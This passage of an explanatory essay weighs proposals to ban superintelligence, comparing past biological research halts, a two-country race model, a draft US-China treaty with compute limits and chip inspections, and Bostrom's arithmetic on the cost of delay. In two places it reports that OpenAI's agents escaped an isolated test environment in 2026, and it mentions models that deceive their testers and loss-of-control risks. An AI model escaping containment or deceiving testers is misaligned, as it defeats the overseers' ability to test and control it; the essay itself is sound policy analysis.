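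Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Asilomar, Paris and Manchester in 2025. Many supported not making a mirror bacterium, but there was more disagreement about how early to stop the research that could lead to one. For example, a mirror ribosome, a molecular machine for making mirror proteins, could help produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The drafters of the superintelligence bills faced the same difficulty with precursors. Nobody had announced a mirror bacterium by late 2026, but this is poor evidence that the restraint works, because the warning had estimated that one was at least a decade away.

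### How the halts compare

| Halt | Condition for resuming | Who judged it | What secured compliance | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | Hazards better evaluated, or adequate containment | The researchers | Peer pressure and NIH funding | Seven months for most work | Containment rules took its place |
| Heritable genome editing (2015) | Safety and efficacy resolved, and broad societal consensus | Nobody named | National laws | Eleven years so far | Continues, with one known breach |
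| Influenza pause (2012) | Time for discussion, at first 60 days | The researchers | Voluntary agreement | One year | The researchers declared it over |
| Influenza funding pause (2014) | A new federal policy | The US government | Withheld funding | Three years and two months | Case-by-case review took its place |
| Mirror bacteria (2024) | Compelling evidence against extraordinary danger | Nobody named | Restraint by researchers and funders | Two years so far | Continues, but nobody could yet break it |

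The halts whose conditions researchers or officials could meet by adopting precautions or procedures all ended within about three years, while the two that require answers about safety itself are still in place. This fits the fear of Dean Ball and other critics that a ban with FLI's conditions would last indefinitely. But three of these halts are recent or short, and other differences may explain the pattern. For example, biologists badly wanted to use recombinant DNA in almost all their work, whereas hardly anyone needs mirror bacteria.

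### Does superintelligence resemble these cases?

These cases answer two common objections to FLI's statement: that nobody has shown superintelligence to be dangerous, and that the statement's conditions are too vague. Berg and colleagues admitted in 1974 that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and their peers still stopped the experiments. Their condition that the risks be "better evaluated" was no more precise than FLI's "broad scientific consensus", but the Asilomar conference and then the NIH turned it into detailed rules within two years. A vague condition can work if some institution has the authority to interpret it, though FLI's statement doesn't name one.

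A more serious difference is that the NIH could end a biologist's career by withdrawing a grant, whereas the leading AI companies raise billions of dollars from investors and customers. The 1976 guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH funding, and private companies followed them voluntarily. Even publicly funded scientists broke them. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing competitors to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it.

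Genome editing shows that a government can restrain private companies whose research it doesn't fund. No American company can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because it would need permission from regulators, who are barred from considering such requests. A licence for large AI training runs could work similarly. But companies can move their work abroad. A New York clinic could not legally complete a mitochondrial procedure in the US, so it created the embryo there and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where the child was born in April 2016.

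In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) doubt that a moratorium or traditional law would control heritable editing. They propose an "informed adaptive consensus" among people in the field. The 1974 halt shows that this can succeed when the practitioners are a few dozen scientists who meet at conferences and share a funder. AI companies have moved in this direction by proposing to pace development, but they compete for the same customers.

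Most of the biological halts also concerned acts that a scientist could recognise in advance. A doctor knows whether she is implanting an edited embryo, and a biologist knows whether he is adding a gene for a toxin. No similar act marks the start of superintelligence. The influenza funding pause is the closest match, because it depended on what an experiment could reasonably be expected to produce. Officials exempted almost half of the projects it first stopped, then replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A ban on superintelligence that relied on forecasts could easily turn into a licensing system in the same way.

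Superintelligence is like mirror life in that nobody has built it, so a prohibition now would come before the danger exists. But Adamala gave up a distant research project, while AI companies would have to give up part of their main business, for which they have already hired staff, bought chips and promised returns to shareholders. The flu researchers stopped similarly late, after they had made the viruses, but they stopped for only a year and fully intended to resume.

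A critic of FLI can argue that fears about recombinant DNA proved exaggerated and that scientists learned this only by resuming work. A supporter can reply that the seven-month delay did little harm, and that researchers resumed with bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory. The supporter's reply is stronger, because having a safe way to gather evidence made it reasonable to end the halt before everyone agreed. AI developers test their models in isolated environments for the same reason, but OpenAI's agents got out of one in the summer of 2026. Until containment is much more reliable, the experience of the 1970s is a poor reason to expect that developers can learn whether superintelligence is safe by building it.

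A single failure would also matter more with superintelligence than with embryo editing. He Jiankui's work led to the birth of three children, and governments could respond by punishing him and tightening the law. One known breach in eleven years is a good record for a rule about embryos, but if the signatories are right about superintelligence, one breach of a ban on it would be catastrophic.

These cases probably make moratoria look more effective than they are, because people remember the halts that researchers obeyed and forget the calls that everyone ignored, such as FLI's 2023 letter.

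## Could a ban hold if a rival country kept building?

If only one country stops developing superintelligence, it may simply give the lead to another that continues. Roussel and colleagues say most criticism of the 2025 statement takes this form. They quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a halt in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence.

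Supporters of a ban accept much of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the US and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, they might gain a couple of years. A national ban would therefore not achieve what the signatories want, so the British draft bill also aims at an international agreement.

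The objection that a rival would keep building is strongest if the rival would stay in control of what it built. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an obedient superintelligence might give its owner unrivalled economic, military and technological power. A country that lost the race might then have to accept the winner's terms to survive.

### Is there a prize for coming first?

Supporters reply that a country would gain nothing by being the first to build a superintelligence that nobody could control, because it would suffer the consequences along with its rivals. The first country to build an atomic bomb, by contrast, could decide whether to use it.

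This reply persuades only people who think loss of control is fairly likely. A president who was 99% sure that any competent laboratory could control the system would worry far more about coming second than about losing control. The reply also won't persuade a leader who expects somebody to build superintelligence anyway and trusts her own engineers more than her rival's. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has similarly said that he is taking part because he believes the race would go on without him. If leaders on both sides think this way, each will speed up because of the other.

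The disagreement therefore depends partly on how likely a loss of control is, how bad it would be compared with losing the race, and how much safety a country gives up by hurrying.

### A model of two rival countries

In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues used these quantities to build a model that tests whether stopping could serve a country's own interests. Two of the seven researchers, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, work at FLI. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but anyone can check its mathematics.

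In the model, two countries each choose once between racing and pausing, and one of them then builds superintelligence. A country receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both countries receive −C. Country A's expected payoff is

P(A wins) × [(1 − a) − aC] + P(B wins) × [(1 − b)(1 − W) − bC]

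Here a is the chance that A loses control if it wins, and b is the chance that B loses control if it wins. Each equals r if the country races and zero if it pauses.

Racing also makes a country faster. If the rivals are equally capable and make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−r/σ))

where σ is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. They describe it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their equations somebody always does, so σ really measures how much luck affects who wins.

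Suppose the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything (W = 1), losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good (C = 2), and σ is 0.1. If racing carries a 5% risk of losing control, a country that races alone wins 62% of the time. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| 5% risk | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.53 |
| A races | 0.53, 0.32 | 0.38, 0.38 |

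A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does. They therefore both race and receive 0.38 each, although they would have received 0.50 each if both had paused. Critics of a ban have this prisoner's dilemma in mind.

If the risk rises to 15%, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, a country that races alone wins 82% of the time, but more of its wins end in disaster.

| 15% risk | B pauses | B races |
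|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
| A races | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.13 |

If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too. Neither country has a reason to break a mutual pause, so a moratorium can be in both countries' self-interest. However, if A expects B to race, A will still race. The model therefore has two stable outcomes at this level of risk, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Pausing is A's better choice only if A is at least 79% sure that B will pause.

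For equal rivals, pausing is the better answer to a pause when

r × (1 + C) ≥ ½ × W × (1 − e^(−r/σ))

With the values above, the preferred choice flips at a risk of about 11%.

### Which assumptions carry the result?

Changing one assumption at a time moves that flip a long way.

| Assumption | Risk above which a country prefers to match its rival's pause |
|---|---|
| As above | 11% |
| Losing control is only as bad as winning is good (C = 1) | 22% |
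| The loser keeps some of the benefits (W = 0.7) | 3% |
| Racing gives the same speed at every level of risk (fixed at the 15% case) | 13% |
| A country that pauses cannot win, and life without superintelligence is worth 0.5 | 17% |

The last row changes the model itself, and it matters most for FLI's proposal. In the original model, a country that pauses can still build superintelligence slowly and without risk, and if both countries pause, one of them is certain to succeed. A prohibition would stop both from building it. Breaking a ban would bring a larger benefit than breaking a pause, because a country that broke the ban alone would face no competitor. At 15% risk, racing against a country that had stopped would have a payoff of 0.55, so both countries would again face the prisoner's dilemma.

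The value of C matters just as much, and no survey can measure it. For anyone who considers human extinction ten times as bad as geopolitical victory is good, a 15% risk means each country should pause even if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Safe Harmony", the one with two stable outcomes "Trust", and the one where both countries race "Preemption".

The assumption that the rivals are equally matched is also convenient. If the risk stays at 15% and C at 2, but A wins 70% of the time when both make the same choice, B would receive 0.30 by pausing alongside A and 0.36 by racing while A paused, so it would race. A would then race too, leaving A with about 0.30 instead of 0.70 and B with about −0.05 instead of 0.30. With the same risk and C, a mutual pause breaks down once the leader's chance of winning passes about 58%. At 90%, the leader would pause whatever its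 rival did and the rival would race to catch up, which is the fourth world, "Subversion".

The country that is behind in AI has the stronger reason to cheat on a treaty banning superintelligence. To keep to the treaty, it would have to get some other benefit from it or face a high risk of getting caught. This is a problem for a treaty between the US and China, because American officials think the US is well ahead.

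The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that it is very uncertain. They also list simplifications that could change the results. Real countries make many decisions over time, more than two might compete, and elected leaders may care more about the next election than about their country's long-term interests. Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to make a moratorium less attractive.

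They also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would bring a stable moratorium closer. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so government concern can also fall.

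The model therefore shows that racing is not necessarily in every country's interest. Whether it is in the interest of the US and China depends on what their leaders believe about the risk, which the model cannot establish.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement meant to make a mutual halt safe for countries to join. Under it, the US and China would lead a coalition that restricted both the scale of AI training and the research that makes AI more capable.

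The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers could carry out smaller runs freely. The ban would rule out training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 whose training took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

The restrictions on research are more controversial. Scher and colleagues say they dislike these restrictions but consider them necessary, because better algorithms let developers do more within any fixed compute limit, by their estimate roughly three times as much each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of computers, and eventually the ones in people's homes.

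Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute required about sevenfold. The treaty would therefore prohibit research that advances general AI or undermines the inspections, but not work on narrow applications.

#### Finding the chips

Monitoring would start with the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, informants and surprise inspections, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Running continuously at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take roughly two to four years to perform a prohibited amount of computation.

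Inspectors would at first need physical access to the monitored chips to tell whether they were being used to train new models or run existing ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking. They reject voluntary registration because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips.

Research is harder to observe. Inspectors could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The rule limiting larger permitted runs to approved methods would also help, since a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

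#### Countries that refuse to join

Members would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would deny chips and chip-making equipment to those that stayed out, and could impose sanctions or visa bans. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could disrupt its work by unspecified "other means", presumably including sabotage and perhaps military force.

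The threat of force might deter a small country, but against a nuclear power it could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. The draft's plan for non-members therefore depends on the US and China both being in the treaty, and it includes no comparably safe way to respond if one of them leaves.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the US would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and AI companies and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also misuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers, although Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people would be a greater danger to freedom. They concede that the treaty might fail, and that leaders who suspected a secret project might one day consider abandoning the treaty and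 building superintelligence themselves.

### What China has said

China's government has repeatedly called for human control of AI, but it does not seem to have endorsed a ban on superintelligence. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration and said in its Global AI Governance Initiative that AI should always remain under human control. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

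A government could say all this and still want its companies to build superintelligence first, provided they controlled it. Alibaba's chief executive announced his plans at a public conference, which suggests he did not expect officials to object.

Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao signed FLI's statement. In March 2024, he and other Chinese researchers met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in Beijing, and they agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Concern about losing control is therefore not only Western, but these scientists have no power over Chinese policy, just as Geoffrey Hinton has none over American policy.

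### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the US, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel to alert each other to AI incidents.

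The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. China calls them the AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Nothing either government has published suggests they discussed banning superintelligence in FLI's sense.

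On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the American side, described modest aims for the two countries, which were to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

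Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. At the summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Yet the next day he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new position for Trump. He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

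Bessent also reported that the presidents had agreed to keep a person involved in every major military operation that uses AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account includes no specific limits on military systems. Like Xi's narrower agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons, this agreement would leave both countries free to build more capable AI.

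The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

Competition intensified while they talked. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He argued in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

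### Are verification and trust the main obstacles?

Inspections could do a lot to help a ban hold, even between governments that distrust each other. In the first table, where the risk is 5%, both countries prefer to race. But if catching a cheat early led the other country to resume building, so that both raced on equal terms, a country would get 0.53 from cheating successfully, 0.38 from being caught, and 0.50 from obeying. It would then do better to obey if the chance of detection were above about one in five. Inspections could therefore deter cheating without being perfect, as long as they caught the cheat before it gained a useful lead.

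A treaty without inspections would be much weaker. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system, and ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years afterwards. A large AI training run would be easier to detect than that programme, because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But a small team with a better algorithm would leave far less evidence, and the draft treaty's interviews and whistleblowers are a less reliable check than counting chips.

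American export controls may make chips harder to count. Tracking new chips is feasible because a few companies dominate production. Bessent said that China was buying few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it succeeds, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories as well as to the existing suppliers, and the controls will have given China a reason to refuse.

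But neither government has said that it wants to stop, and for now that is a bigger obstacle than verification or trust. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither was worried enough to agree to a halt, and nothing either announced in 2026 shows that this has changed. Even perfect inspections would not persuade leaders to stop if they believe they can win the race and control the result.

The behaviour of the American and Chinese governments does not show whether they believe superintelligence is dangerous. A government that considers the risk small would race, and so would one that was frightened but expected its rival to cheat. Offering a mutual halt with inspections could help distinguish the two, because a frightened government would have reason to accept and a confident one would refuse. As far as is publicly known, neither government has made such an offer.

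Scher and colleagues would begin with smaller steps to build confidence, and the alert channel could be one of them. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Using the channel would give officials some practice in sharing sensitive information before anyone asked them to open a data centre to foreign inspectors. But chips will spread and algorithms will improve while diplomats build trust, which will make a ban harder to verify.

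## What would a ban cost, and could it ever be lifted?

Even if every country complied with a ban on superintelligence, people would lose any benefits it might have brought. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects mainly to this loss. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro said that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower families' costs. He called these benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks "speculative", and he wants safety work to continue alongside development.

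However, the tangible benefits come from existing systems, which FLI's ban would not affect. The benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its harms. Castro's objection is stronger against the American bill, which would also pause ordinary frontier models. According to ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), he prefers incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. These safeguards suit accidents that people can survive and learn from.

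Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book persuaded many people to fear superintelligence, makes a more careful case about the harm of waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He writes that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

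### What a year's delay costs

Suppose superintelligence would end most deaths. At 170,000 a day, a year's delay would cost about 60 million lives. Among 8 billion people that is

60 million / 8 billion = 0.75%

so the delay would break even if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%.

People who disagree about the risk get very different answers from this arithmetic. Dean Ball told Shapira that he puts the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Removing a 0.01% risk of extinction would save 800,000 lives on average, enough to justify a delay of about five days. Removing a 10% risk, the median in AI Impacts' survey, would justify 13 years. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stays unregulated. If losing control meant extinction, removing that risk would justify a delay of more than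 a century.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a success would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

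Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, so the 97% figure is not a recommendation. The formula also relies on an average, and he notes that x can stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest very long lives would therefore roughly break even, though almost nobody would accept it.

### How long would it be worth waiting?

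His next model lets safety research reduce the risk over time. If the initial risk is p₀ and it shrinks at a continuous rate r, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match 40 years of remaining life. But only about 0.78% of people actually die each year, because most are still young. His simplification therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the two death rates give these delays:

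| Initial risk of extinction | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | Best delay at today's 0.78% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 4 to 5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

The true answers lie between the two columns, because people alive today will die at a rising rate as they age. For delays of up to about a decade, the answers should be closer to the right-hand column.

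Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, as does an aversion to gambling with one's life, while a better quality of life after superintelligence arrives shortens it. He finds long waits worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. If research is fast, developers need not wait long, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting does little to reduce the risk.

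The best launch date also varies between people. About one in ten 85-year-olds in rich countries dies within a year, against roughly one in 1,000 25-year-olds. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from superintelligence by about ten percentage points for the older person, but only a tenth of a point for the younger one. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst-off would mean launching sooner.

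Bostrom would pause late, once a system exists, because researchers could then probe it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a burst of safety progress in the first months, and summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The signatories want to stop before a superintelligent system is built, because they fear it would be dangerous even in the laboratory. Bostrom's timing would be better if developers could reliably contain such a system, but OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test environment.

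### Doubtful benefits and future generations

The break-even figure of 0.75 points assumes that superintelligence would work as hoped and that only people alive today count. Different assumptions would change the figure substantially.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that offsets a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would end most deaths | 0.75 points |
| It has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone instead | 0.6 points |
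| It has only a one-in-ten chance of ending most deaths | 0.075 points |
| It would end most deaths, and a trillion future people also count | 0.006 points |
| The same, and it would remove other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 0.11 points |

Doubt about the benefit matters less if you count years of life instead of lives. At a one-in-ten chance of the benefit, the break-even cut would then be about 0.6 points, because each person could expect fewer remaining years and so would lose fewer to extinction.

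Medical advances made without superintelligence could also make waiting less harmful. Tegmark wants companies to concentrate on controllable tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps researchers find drugs. If such tools halved the death rate, half as many people would die during each year of delay. Bostrom accepts a version of this argument. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years.

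Counting future generations makes extinction far worse than a delay, but it doesn't justify waiting forever, because people would remain exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might remove. This is why the last figure in the table is higher than the one above it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". He also found that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more risk.

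Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the online discussion of the paper, he said he would not endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, though it might form part of a more plausible one. One critic there still expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, counts his own chance of living to 65 among the things at stake.

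The calculation is therefore a poor reason to reject a ban, although it is a good reason to count delay as a harm. Anyone who thinks the risk is 10% and that research can reduce it should be willing to wait several years, even if they consider only people alive today. A ban lasting many decades is harder to defend on those terms.

### Would the ban ever end?

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met FLI's two conditions. Probably very few did when they were new. Supporters can answer that a mistake with mobile phones could not have killed everyone. But either condition could also go unmet for reasons unrelated to danger, since experts may never agree and some of the public would refuse even a safe system.

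Bostrom describes how a temporary ban could last through repeated postponement. He compares it to someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. Whenever the date for lifting the ban arrived, officials could decide to wait a little longer. Each delay could be rational for them, because if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group has good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion. A ban that worked worldwide would probably need such a body.

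Officials also have an incentive to delay, because the public would blame them for approving a disaster but couldn't identify the patients who died because approval came late. Ball adds that regulators lock in the assumptions of their time. His example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which judges drugs by average results in large groups, although many diseases now seem to need treatments tailored to individual patients. He says the businesses that run large trials have an interest in keeping them. Ball also expects groups threatened by AI to use any regulator to block useful systems, for example by asking it to consider job losses.

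If nobody ever learns to control superintelligence, a permanent ban is the right result. Permanence is a drawback only if the ban outlasts the danger, so a good remedy would require someone to check whether the danger has passed.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, would be the simplest remedy. The American ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" ended this way in 2004, after ten years, because Congress didn't renew it. With superintelligence this would be dangerous, because a deadlocked legislature could let the ban lapse while most scientists still expected a catastrophe. FLI's wording forbids lifting the ban in that situation. Sunset clauses also don't reliably end laws. Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

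A scheduled review fits the 2025 statement better. Legislators might have to debate the ban and vote on it every five years, but it would stay in force unless they chose to lift it. The vote could become a formality. Naming a body to prepare for it would help, particularly if that body had to publish whether each condition was met, what evidence was missing, and how many people might die because the ban lasted another five years. If it found both conditions met, the legislature could have six months to vote. Britain legalised mitochondrial donation in much the same way.

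Neither bill does this for superintelligence. The closest provision is the pause Sanders and Casar propose for other advanced AI, which at least makes one institution responsible for ending it.

Legislators could also have compute limits and lists of precursors expire every few years unless renewed, since these restrictions block some useful systems, while keeping the ban on superintelligence itself in place. If the restrictions lapsed by accident, the ban would be harder to enforce, but building superintelligence would still be illegal.

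### Who would enforce it, and who would profit?

Ball fears tyranny more than losing the AI race to China. He described to Shapira a state where a few people control the tools of violence, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass has little practical say. He thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make that future more likely.

Bostrom also worries that a strong enforcement agency could push society toward totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security would move AI work into the armed forces, with less openness and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. The British draft binds the Crown, so it has no such exemption. A verified international ban could also avoid one, but then AI development could not continue anywhere, even if the ban turned out to be a mistake.

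The power enforcers would need depends on what they have to monitor. Inspectors have monitored uranium for decades without much effect on ordinary people's freedom, and large data centres are at least as easy to find as enrichment plants. Policing research is more intrusive, because it means questioning scientists about their ideas. Enforcement would also grow more intrusive over time, as better algorithms let smaller groups of computers do dangerous work. A five-year ban would therefore threaten liberty much less than a fifty-year one.

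Incumbent firms could gain from a licensing system, since they can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up cannot. A flat limit on capability would instead stop the leaders from moving further ahead while rivals caught up, which should push prices down. Competition would suffer most under the arrangement Ball expects, in which only a single authorised group may build superintelligence. FLI's statement includes no exemption for such a group, though governments might want one.

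Supporters reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than a ban would. Tegmark said that some signatories, on both left and right, fear that workers would come to depend on handouts from a few technology companies. If the owners of a superintelligence could control it, they might need neither workers nor soldiers. Compared with that, a register of chips, with independent courts to restrain its inspectors, is a modest danger, though a permanent agency with power over what scientists may study would be a more serious one.

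### A sudden jump when the ban ends

Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a ban. Bostrom warns that this would create an overhang, a large stock of unused capacity that could let developers advance explosively once the ban ended. In an extreme case, the ban would last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could govern it.

The size of the jump depends on what the ban covers. Suppose it lasts five years, and a given sum of money buys twice as much computing every two years. If better algorithms also made each operation three times as productive every year, which is the recent rate by Scher and colleagues' estimate, a developer could train with the equivalent of

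3⁵ × 2^2.5 ≈ 1,400

times as much compute for the same money. If restrictions on research cut the yearly gain from algorithms to 20%, the multiple would be only about 14. The restrictions that most threaten scientific freedom would therefore also do the most to prevent a sudden jump.

FLI's ban would allow AI to improve until it was just short of superintelligence, so people would have more time to adapt than under a general pause. Regulators could also lift the ban in steps. If they let developers double their effective compute every six months, a 1,400-fold increase would take about five years, and testers could stop the process if a system behaved badly. But stopping might be politically difficult once companies had begun to invest again.

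### Does the campaign distract from present harms?

Some critics think the campaign addresses the wrong problem, and focus instead on harms rooted in existing inequality. Oldenburg and Papyshev distinguish them from people who fear extinction and from accelerationists who want AI developed without restraint.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence serves the companies building it. By warning of catastrophe, their leaders present themselves as indispensable guardians and attract investment, while the public hears less about warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance or the air pollution from Elon Musk's AI company in Memphis. He adds that research money and young academics' careers follow the same trend. He says this talk has also shaped regulation, citing Britain's testing of frontier models and President Biden's executive order, which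 put its strictest duties on the developers of the largest models. But that order was no longer in force when his essay appeared.

The accusation that such warnings are hype predates the call for a ban. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called a similar warning in 2023 "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The accusation was more plausible against the 2023 warning, which the heads of leading AI companies signed, than against a call to ban a product some of them hope to sell. Mary-Anne Williams rejected the accusation in the essay that Asia Times reprinted, calling superintelligence a strategic goal backed by hundreds of billions of dollars.

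O'Sullivan has more in common with the signatories of FLI's statement than he suggests. He complains that people who accept AGI as inevitable "stop asking whether it should be built". The signatories are asking that question, and they want the public to have a say in the answer.

More moderate critics object to putting superintelligence first. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term dangers seriously but argues that superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models already need urgent regulation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue*, want researchers to focus less on the worst conceivable outcome and more on how institutions use AI now, since any future system will grow out of those arrangements. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for addressing more urgent harms first because researchers have limited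 resources. It also cited signs that AI progress had slowed. Progress has since sped up, which makes postponing the longer-term problem harder to defend.

Legislative time and research money are limited, so the two causes do compete to some extent. But a politician can work on both, as Alex Sobel has done through his bill and his human rights committee. Some measures also serve both causes. Incident reports and outside audits, for example, could reveal a biased hiring system as well as a model that deceives its testers, while a ban on superintelligence alone would not help people the hiring system rejected.
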